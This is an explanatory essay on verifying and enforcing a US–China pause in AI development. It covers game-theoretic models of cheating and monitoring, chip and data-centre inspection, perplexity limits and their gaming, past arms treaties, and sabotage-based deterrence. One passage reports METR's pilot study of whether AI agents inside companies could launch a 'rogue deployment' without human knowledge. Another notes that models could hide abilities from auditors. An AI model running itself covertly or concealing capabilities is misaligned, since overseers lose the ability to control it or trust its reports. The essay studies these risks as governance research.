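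2. The other country, the follower, accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race and each receives R.
3. If it accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring in advance.
4. Each country decides whether to pause or to advance in secret, without knowing what the other has chosen.
5. If only one advances, inspectors may discover it at any time. The discovery is useful only within the response window, the period in which the other country can still undo the advantage.
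6. After a timely discovery, the country that paused decides whether to resume development. If it does, both receive R. If it keeps waiting, or if no discovery comes in time, the cheater receives T and the other country receives S.

If both countries pause, each receives C. With the running payoffs, a country that learns of a breach in time will resume development, because it then receives R (1.0) rather than S (0.6).

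Compared with keeping the agreement, a country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if inspectors miss the breach and loses 1.5 if they find it in time. Cheating has no expected benefit if the chance of timely detection is at least (T − C)/(T − R), or 32%. This equals the threshold for δ under the grim trigger, with the probability of retaliation in place of the weight the cheater gives to the period of retaliation.

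The chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−m × window). For this to reach 32%, m must be at least

0.383/(response window in months).

If the window is 12 months, m must be about 0.032. At that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but would have a 32% chance of finding it within the first 12.

Neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from mutual restraint compared with mutual racing. At a price of 27m, they will accept an m of at most 0.056, or one finding every 18 months. The minimum m for a 12-month window costs each country 0.86, more than half of its gain from the agreement.

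Monitoring within these bounds is meant to deter a breakout and would do little to stop one. A country that tried to break out would succeed 68% of the time at the minimum level of monitoring and 51% of the time at the highest level both countries would accept. Reducing that to 10% would require an m of 0.19, more than three times the most they would accept. The agreement therefore depends on each government calculating as the model assumes. A government that valued winning more than its rival realised, or that overestimated its ability to hide, might try to break out and would have a good chance of success.

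### Why the window shrinks

If the follower secretly advances while the leader is paused, the response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. The main example sets the restart time to zero.

Gan bases the catch-up time on estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group puts the American lead over China at four to eight months, but thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Catching up takes longer than the lead suggests because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms, and a follower has less left to copy as it gets closer. If u is the ratio of copied progress to a follower's own research when the leader stops, and both have been moving at the same steady speed, the catch-up time is

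(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

times the original lead. A 12-month catch-up and a six-month lead give a ratio of 2, which requires a u of about 3.9. Copying would then account for about 80% of the follower's progress at the start. This share follows from the two estimates and the model, and is not a measurement.

A pause freezes the capability of both countries' AI systems, but both countries can keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After two years of full compliance, each country has 16 times the computing power it started with and could do research four times as fast. The follower is no closer to the leader, but it could close the gap much sooner if it cheated. The window for detecting cheating would shrink by three-quarters if the follower relied only on its own research, but it shrinks by about half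 because the follower also copies the leader, and more chips don't speed up copying.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Least monitoring that deters (findings a month) | Payoff from the agreement after paying for it | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | yes |
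| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | no |

According to Gan, the two bounds on monitoring meet at month 18.9, when the window is 6.9 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but doing so would leave each of them worse off than having no agreement.

A fixed deadline for detecting breaches can therefore become too long. Suppose a treaty requires inspectors to discover any breach within a year, which is just fast enough on the first day. If the follower starts cheating in month 12 and inspectors find out ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found out. A treaty could avoid this by shortening the deadline each year or by ending the pause sooner.

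### What moves the date

The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
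| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Copying provides 41% of the follower's initial progress, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower is six months behind, with equal computing power and no copying | never |
| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | never |

The model stops applying at 31.8 months because, after that point, the proposed 36-month pause would end before a secret programme could catch up.

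Joint safety research makes the agreement more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the risk of catastrophe during a three-year pause falls by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%, if the follower does as much safety research as the leader. Applying the same proportional cut to the 10% risk in the game lowers it to 6.8% and raises C from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and each country will pay more for monitoring, so a window of 5.4 months is long enough. The benefit remains as long as checking the safety research adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

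This calculation assumes that the research makes only the pause safer. But the countries would keep what they had learned if the agreement collapsed, so a later race would be safer too. If the research also reduced the risks of racing by a tenth, from 20% to 18% for one racer and from 40% to 36% for two, cooperation would end at about month 18, slightly earlier than with no joint research. How much joint research prolongs cooperation, and perhaps whether it does so at all, therefore depends on how much safer it would make racing.

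Evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to cheating. A follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it approaches the leader, and all of its progress speeds up as it adds chips. If it is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader, it can catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible, but only for about five months.

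When the countries are also equal in capability, any secret progress puts the cheater ahead at once. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead equals the progress a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed, cooperation can last about a year. This is another reason to doubt that a close race makes a truce easier, although a leader far ahead creates a different problem. If the leader would win 55% of open races instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement and has more reason to cheat, so cooperation ends at month 10.8.

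A larger prize has a similar effect at first. Doubling the value of strategic control from 4 to 8 would bring the date forward to about month 11, because it raises the temptation to cheat more than it raises what the countries would pay for monitoring.

### What the model assumes

Gan presents these dates as consequences of the chosen inputs, not as forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The date depends most on the cost of monitoring, an input with no empirical basis, and on the growth of computing power. Other inputs matter much less. For example, doubling the time that AI would take, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists moves the date only from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

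A more basic assumption is that the follower wins its prize as soon as it passes the paused leader. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader if the leader waits out the full three years. But the leader then restarts, does research much faster, and still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. If only the first to reach that level wins, the follower cannot win by cheating. The speed of detection matters if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it before the leader recovered.

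The model also keeps the leader's window for a secret advance fixed at 12 months, but the leader adds chips during the pause too, so this window should also shrink. If 12 months of full-speed progress by the leader would be decisive, the follower is the one that runs out of time, and cooperation ends at month 12.4.

The game assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, that a timely discovery always restores an even race, and that the countries don't discount the future. Relaxing these assumptions would probably make cooperation harder. Discounting, for example, would weaken a late punishment, as it does in the simple rule for k rounds. But the countries also play the game only once. If they expected to renew the agreement repeatedly, each would have more to lose by cheating. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout, as in the simple repeated game.

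With the much higher risks of racing in Gan's simulation, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, the leader would rather tolerate a breach than restart the race. If a full-speed race carried a lower risk, of about 28%, the agreement would be worth so little that cooperation would end almost immediately.

### Plan A's five-year pause

Gan offers the model as a test for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for managing the development of superintelligence. The project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The American and Chinese governments would act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the two countries would agree to a "verified slowdown." Under the plan, they would reach a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it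 in 2040.

A five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in the main example. If computing power kept doubling every six months, the response window under Gan's equations would be about 1.1 months by the end. For the agreement to last five years, monitoring would have to cost about a sixth of the assumed price.

But Gan assumes that computing power grows by 300% a year, and Plan A's projection for those years is lower. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson's critique for Forethought, quotes the plan's projection for 2034 to 2040, which works out at 26% to 100% a year. The next table uses slower growth in the same equations and leaves the other inputs unchanged.

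| Annual growth in computing power | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| 300% (main example) | 18.9 |
| 100% (top of Plan A's range) | about 42 |
| 58% (middle of Plan A's range) | about 65 |

At the middle of the range, the agreement would outlast the pause, so the comparison with 18.9 months makes Plan A look weaker than it is, at least on this point.

Other features of the plan shorten the response window. Its pause begins when AI can match top human experts, whereas the pause in Gan's example begins when AI can only automate software engineering. In the model, research at the higher level is ten times as fast for the same computing power. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's estimate that, without a deal, AI would go from that level to superintelligence in two months. If the response window were two months, m would have to be at least 0.19, more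 than three times the level the countries in the example would pay for.

Plan A would also make the rivals more alike. According to Forethought, China would nearly catch up with the United States in computing power and would catch up in algorithms because companies would have to publish them. Both changes would give each country less time to respond to a breach by the other.

Forethought also estimates how quickly AI could improve itself if the deal collapsed. The estimate starts in about 2030, when the plan begins to hold back software progress. In it, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes self-improvement about five times as fast. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Detection that took several days could then come too late.

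These figures extend one rule of thumb across a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power, so the exact times mean little. Gan more mildly assumes that a tenfold increase makes research only about 3.2 times as fast. But the AI Futures Project accepts that computing power left unused under an international agreement could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement ended, and this is why Plan A includes a threat to destroy data centres, which a later section examines.

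The time available for detection also depends on where a country cheats. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the plan's estimate that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In a follow-up post, *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about such projects and remain very uncertain. If the estimate is roughly right, inspectors would have years to find a hidden cluster of chips, but perhaps only days or weeks to notice that a declared data centre had switched to forbidden research.

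## What can inspectors observe?

A hidden cluster of AI chips is the breach that inspectors have the most time to find, and it is also the easiest to find. The chips come from a few factories, so hiding them leaves a gap in the records. A declared data centre that switches to forbidden research leaves no such gap, because it goes on using the same chips, buildings and electricity.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that an agreement may be politically possible only if each state can tell whether the others are complying. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) survey verification methods, assuming that a well-resourced state is trying to defeat them. They think most of these methods need years of research, but that physical access to data centres can often make up for missing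 technology. The table is ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to observe.

| Object | What a party would declare | Who would check | Signs of a breach | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production, sales and locations | Inspectors at factories and data centres | Chips missing from the count | Inspections could start now |
| Data centres | Sites, number of chips, power supply | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | Undeclared sites, unexplained power use | Usable now for large sites, weak for small ones |
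| Large training runs | A log of the work each chip did | Inspectors who rerun some of the work | Chip time that the log does not explain | Mostly needs years of research |
| Models inside a company | The most capable models and their uses | Outside evaluators | Abilities or uses that nobody declared | Voluntary pilot in 2026 |
| Research ideas | Projects, staff and computing budgets | Resident evaluators and whistleblowers | Progress that declared work does not explain | Interviews could start now, but no method is reliable |

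### Chips and data centres

In the simplest scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, a country declares its AI chips, and international inspectors visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips are added to the count at the factory. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary, adds a cross-check in which the leading chip producers would hand over their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the computing power of the declared projects.

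Even a small gap in the count can matter. Plan A expects inspectors to miss 1.5% of chips, which would be 150,000 chips in a country that owned ten million. An accurate count also depends on stopping smugglers and on good records of chips sold before the agreement.

Chips might eventually report their own locations. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay would limit how far away it could be. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the signal being sent must come from within 1,500 kilometres. Inspectors would not need to enter the building, and the host would reveal only a rough location. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think current chips probably need better protection against key extraction.

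Satellite images and electricity records can help inspectors find undeclared data centres, but work best for large ones. If each chip and its cooling draw two kilowatts, a site with 100,000 chips needs 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A site with 5,000 chips needs only 10 megawatts, about as much as a large factory. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so twenty of these smaller sites could together do the work of the large one. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, and they warn that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centres.

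### Large training runs

Inspectors who know where the chips are still need to find out what they are being used for. If an agreement banned training runs above a certain amount of computing, each data centre would keep a log of its work, and inspectors would rerun a sample to check the log's accuracy. The data centre would then have to show that the unverified chip time was too little for a forbidden run.

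A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify 95% of them, 3.6 million remain unverified. A forbidden training run that needed 36 million chip-hours would take ten months of this unverified time, or one month if ten such data centres pooled their unverified chip-hours. If the efficiency of AI software doubled every six months, the same run would need only 9 million chip-hours a year later, and a single data centre could finish it in two and a half months. Inspectors would then have to verify almost 99% of the chip-hours to make the run take ten months again.

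Rerunning the work also requires a data centre that both sides trust with their code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order." They doubt that power use alone would reveal what kind of work a chip was doing if the operator tried to disguise it.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links inside the group and a very slow link to everything else. Suppose the group runs a model with a trillion parameters and produces 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) a second. At four bytes each, the tokens need a link of only 0.4 megabytes a second. To train the same model together with other groups, the group would have to share updates of about two terabytes, and each update would take 58 days over that link. Compressing the updates or sending them less often would narrow this gap, but it is very large to begin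 with. Scher and Thiergart think that minor changes to existing technology and physical access to the chips would be enough to enforce such a limit, without access to the code.

A slow link would do less to stop research by AI agents, because the agents mainly run existing models. Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining but acknowledge that agreements may eventually need to cover later stages of training and the use of finished models.

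### Hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and reports whether the chip is following agreed rules. It could compare the contents of the chip's memory with the declared work, or control which other chips the chip connects to. If anyone tampered with its enclosure, the device would disable itself. Inspectors could confirm, without seeing the code, that the work was permitted.

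Both sides have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie note that people have long suspected the American National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, and a state might fear the same of a security chip designed by its rival. They suggest putting two processors in each device, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. In their example, the second processor raises the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

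Inspectors would also have to check that factories built the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie propose intensive testing of a random sample, perhaps one device in every thousand. If a state slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time. That is about twice the 32% chance of timely detection needed to deter cheating in Gan's example, provided that the test identifies the compromised device and the result arrives in time. With 100 compromised devices, the chance falls to about 10%. A state would need many compromised chips to train a powerful model in secret, but perhaps only one to copy a model out of a protected data centre. The sample would almost certainly miss a single device, so Aarne and Petrie also propose other safeguards, including factory cameras, resident observers and the random allocation of devices to customers.

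In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version of these devices in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In August 2026, AI Frontiers was still looking for a way to do without them, because privacy-preserving tools that could withstand a hostile state were not ready. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mostly on human inspectors.

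### METR's pilot inside four companies

A company's most capable models are often unreleased, and outsiders can't test them without access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot from 16 February to 16 March in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR some of this access. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how their staff used and monitored AI and how quickly their models were improving.

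METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made one highly robust against efforts to stop it. METR expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

The pilot had mixed results as a trial of inspection. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But any company could have left without explanation before it approved the use of its private information. Each could also remove such information from the report, and METR mentioned these removals only if it thought they were highly relevant to its conclusions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment,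 and it writes that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." If companies can leave silently, the one with the most to hide has the strongest reason to leave, and its rivals may never learn that it took part.

Occasional assessments also leave gaps. METR tentatively planned the next one for late 2026. If assessments came eight months apart, a company could start a forbidden project just after one and work on it until the next. Even if every assessment caught every breach, an eight-month interval would be short enough only for about the first year of the pause in Gan's example.

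### Evaluators who stay

Evaluators who worked inside a company all year could close that gap. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* details the access Amodei has promised outside evaluators. They would come from several organisations, verify safety practices, report incidents and track three measures: how much of the company's AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The last might reveal a breach of a pause, because a company that had stopped developing stronger models should have moved its chips to other work.

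The AI Frontiers commentary would extend this to rival states. Under its proposed "whole-lab inspection", American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, work logs and code, question employees, and see what every large group of chips was doing. They would check the biggest computing jobs first, and could limit how long AI agents worked on their own. The commentary argues that this needs no new technology, since companies already record most of this information for their own purposes.

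That is a good answer to the claim that verification must wait for better chips. But the inspectors would depend heavily on records kept by the people they were inspecting, and a government that wanted to cheat could try to falsify those records or do the work elsewhere. The proposal therefore still needs the count of chips.

Research ideas are the hardest thing to inspect. A better training method may fit in a short document, and researchers can sometimes test one on a few chips. Inspectors might notice that a model had improved more than its declared training could explain, but by then the idea would already be in use. Interviews and whistleblower protection may be the best ways to detect such ideas. Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective for many kinds of agreement.

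Even inspectors with very good access may be unable to tell what is happening. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both the evaluators and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so a rival would have to take METR's published main conclusions largely on trust.

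### Choosing a limit that inspectors can measure

An agreement to slow down also has to define what counts as too fast. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of eight means that the model predicts as well, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

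On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence, calling perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ." Constantin notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that crossed it.

Perplexity is a single number that an auditor can calculate, and it covers improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity reflects only pretraining. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems by trying tasks and receiving feedback. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes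 that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on perplexity would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure ignores progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare between companies. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, worry more about companies gaming the measure than about comparison, because a third party could test every company's models on the same text. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary English, however capable it was. Auditors would spot that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to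 read the training code and data, or briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

It may also be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might change how it divides text into tokens, or train its models to predict several tokens at once, for good engineering reasons. If the rules don't cover such a change, a rival can't tell whether the change is a breach, and may retaliate against a company that has kept its word.

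Larsen and colleagues add that companies could keep discovering better algorithms while staying under the limit. A company that later broke the agreement could use all of them at once and catch up very quickly, leaving its rivals less time to respond. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because they think it would gain some time and developers could improve the standard later. They would prefer to limit algorithmic progress as well, but inspectors would then have to monitor research ideas.

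### What inspection gives away

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an agreement needs enough monitoring to assure each side that the other is complying, but that this monitoring may also help a rival to attack by revealing where a state's forces are, how they work and where they are weak. If the least monitoring that assures compliance is more than a state can safely allow, the two sides will go on arming even though both would prefer a deal. Gan's game also has a minimum and a maximum level of monitoring, but its maximum comes from the cost of monitoring.

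Coe and Vaynman found this problem in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in competition between the great powers in the 1920s and 1930s, and in the Cold War.

An inspector at an AI company might learn how to build a better model, what the armed forces use it for, or which data centres to attack. AI Frontiers argues that inspection would reveal little more than states can already learn by stealing most of the companies' trade secrets. This is only partly convincing, because theft takes time and may miss a great deal. An inspector with access to all the code could help a follower catch up quickly, and evenly matched rivals have less time to respond to a breach. AI Frontiers' argument also concerns commercial secrets more than military ones.

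Companies face a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment, which protected its position against competitors. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying that publishing OpenAI's figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand." But companies under one government can show their secrets to a regulator that does not compete with them. Two rival states have no such neutral party unless they create one, and each would still worry about whom the inspectors worked for.

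### START and the Biological Weapons Convention

The New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which took effect in 2011, limited what nuclear inspectors could see. Each country could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted the warheads on it. The host could cover the warheads first, so the inspectors learned how many there were but not how they worked. The inspections depended on both governments' continuing consent. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

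The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through an organisation that appeared to do civilian research. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Much better evidence came in 1989, when the director of one of the programme's institutes defected to Britain. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

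Inspections might not have prevented this, because biological weapons are much harder to inspect than missiles. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a small stock of bacteria can be grown into a large one. Coe and Vaynman's problem kept inspections out of the convention altogether when the United States rejected negotiators' draft inspection system in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and trade secrets at risk.

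Katzke and Futerman think AI is closer to the nuclear case. They write that verification has worked when the forbidden activity was easy to distinguish from civilian ones and separate from the wider economy, and that a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions. A huge dedicated project might meet them, but developers use the same chips for forbidden training as for ordinary business, and AI that automates research could be useful to almost any company. Inspectors can count chips, somewhat as they count missiles, but research on algorithms has more in common with biology.

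Rivals can also develop inspection methods together before they fully trust each other. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting the size of such tests, but ratified it only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to check compliance.

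## Would a violation be punished?

If inspectors catch a country breaking an agreement, the country that kept its word must decide whether to punish the breach. The threat of punishment has already failed to prevent the breach, and carrying it out makes sense only if that leaves the punisher better off than letting the breach pass. If it doesn't, a rival that can work this out has little to fear from being caught.

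### When restarting is worthwhile

In Gan's game, a country that learns of a breach in time can restart its own development or go on waiting. Gan shows that restarting is the better choice when

(chance of surviving mutual racing) × (expected share of the prize) > (extra cost of racing) + (extra risk) × (value of survival).

With the payoffs from the running example, restarting gives the country an even chance of strategic control. That chance is worth 2, and the country has a 60% chance of surviving to enjoy it, so the expected benefit is 1.2. Development costs 0.6 more than waiting, and the additional 20 percentage points of risk reduce the expected value of survival by 0.2. The threat to restart is credible because the benefit exceeds the total loss of 0.8.

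A more dangerous race lowers the benefit of restarting and raises the loss. If nothing else changes, restarting stops being worthwhile once the risk from mutual racing passes about 53%. At the 80% risk in Gan's simulation, the benefit is 0.4 and the loss is 1.2. The country would then rather let its rival win than join the race, so even perfect monitoring would not deter a breach. Cooperation in the simulation can therefore begin only around month six, when safety research has made a race survivable enough for the threat to be credible. A larger prize would also make the threat more credible, but at 80% risk, strategic control would have to be worth more than 12 instead of 4.

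In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat to race forever also stops being credible above the upper cutoff, but firms there do not need the threat to hold back. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger depends only on the leading firm, so a firm that breaks the agreement faces the full hazard even if nobody retaliates.

In Gan's example, a lone racer faces only a 20% risk. If that risk were also 80%, racing alone would be worth 0.2, far less than the 2.5 from mutual restraint, and neither country would need deterring. The lack of a threat to punish violations matters most when governments believe it is fairly safe for one country to race but very dangerous for two.

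### Why both sides may prefer to forgive

Even a credible threat to race may not hold if the two sides can renegotiate after a breach. Suppose both use a grim trigger, δ is 0.9, and one of them has just cheated. Racing forever is now worth 10 to each, while returning to restraint is worth 25, so both would gain 15 by agreeing to forgive the breach. But a country that expects forgiveness can cheat, keep the 0.7 it gains, and lose nothing afterwards, so the prospect of a settlement weakens the threat.

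Economists call this problem renegotiation. An equilibrium is "weakly renegotiation-proof" if the players never reach a point where both would strictly prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) notes that in such an equilibrium the punisher must do at least as well while punishing as it did under the agreement. A grim trigger fails this test because mutual racing gives the punisher 1.0 instead of 2.5.

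One punishment that the punisher would not want to call off is for the cheater to hold back for one round while the other side races. The punisher would get 3.2 and the cheater 0.6, and both would then return to restraint. With these payoffs, this punishment deters cheating when δ is at least 0.37, the same threshold as under tit for tat. A country that has cheated will accept the punishment if δ is at least 0.21, because refusing only postpones it.

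A major power that cheated is unlikely to accept a punishment that requires it to pause while its rival moves ahead, and it would certainly refuse if one round could give the rival a permanent lead. A milder punishment might require the cheater to share what it had learned, or to idle some of its chips until the other side caught up.

Forgiveness is not automatic either, because the victim of a breach has to believe that the cheater will behave better next time, and the breach is evidence that it won't. Leaders may also want to look firm to their voters or to other rivals. Such motives can make a threat more credible than the payoffs alone would, but they also make an unnecessary race harder to stop.

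### Racing, sanctions and chips

States could use other punishments besides a return to racing.

| Punishment | What the cheater loses | What it costs the punisher | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resumed racing | Its lead and the benefits of the agreement | The benefits of the agreement | Not credible if a race is too dangerous |
| Trade sanctions | Exports, imports and investment | Its own trade with the cheater | Slow, and both sides gain by lifting them |
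| Chip restrictions | Future computing power | Sales | Chips already installed keep running |
| Disabling the project | The project, at least for a time | A risk of retaliation or war | Nobody can undo a mistaken attack |

*Against racing to AGI* takes severe economic sanctions as the baseline, since states already use them in other disputes. It argues that enforcement would have to be very strong, and perhaps respond to quite small violations, but it finds few concrete proposals. In the running example, if a country could not credibly threaten to restart and had a 32% chance of detecting a breach in time, sanctions would have to reduce the cheater's payoff by about 2.2, more than half the value of strategic control. Sanctions that began only after the cheater had won might do it very little harm.

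Chip restrictions have an advantage over general sanctions because they also protect the country that imposes them. They slow the cheater's AI development, which gives that country a reason to carry out its threat even if it no longer hopes to restore the agreement.

The protection may be modest, however. In Gan's simulation, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as a hardware restriction might, raises this to 13.5 months, while halving the rate at which it copies the leader raises it to 14.9 months. A country also cannot threaten to impose restrictions already in force, such as some American chip controls on China, though it can offer to lift them as a reward for compliance.

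### Threats to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a threat that does not require the punisher to join a dangerous race. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce superintelligence, and they want to turn that expectation into a stable system of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities.

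Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that such a threat could be credible. Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect states to see a rival's superintelligence as a threat to their survival, and they add that no state could rely on a rival's promises of peace. States also have the means to act, because leading AI projects depend on huge data centres that are hard to bury, companies with weak security, and a chip supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

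Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it would use sabotage to stop a rival's AI project before it was finished. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat can therefore work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), each side in such a system needs enough visibility into its rival's work and enough ability to sabotage it. An agreement with inspectors could provide the visibility. Under Plan A, for example, both governments would know the locations of the data centres they threatened to destroy. But by the plan's estimate, inspectors would miss 1.5% of chips, so some computing power might survive even if an attack destroyed every declared site.

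Critics doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a project. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. It cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, as a successful attack that probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In war games its author had seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both but stopped neither.

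Researchers at RAND add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. The running example partly supports this objection, because a racer that would lose only its extra development costs is not deterred unless its chance of being stopped is at least 54%.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend money on hardening its project, and it might choose less dangerous research methods to avoid provoking an attack. It would also reveal its intentions by refusing talks and inspections. Slowing and exposing the race would be useful, but deterrence would still have failed to prevent it.

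### Red lines

A threat to punish a breach also requires agreement on what counts as a breach. In nuclear deterrence, the launch of a weapon is an unmistakable breach. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no equivalent, so a developer could advance in steps that each seemed too small to justify an attack.

Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a red line. MIRI thinks this line comes too late, because automated research might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could respond, and because AI's contribution to research will grow smoothly. The disagreement between Anthropic and METR over a milder threshold supports the second point, and a foreign intelligence agency would probably see less evidence than METR did.

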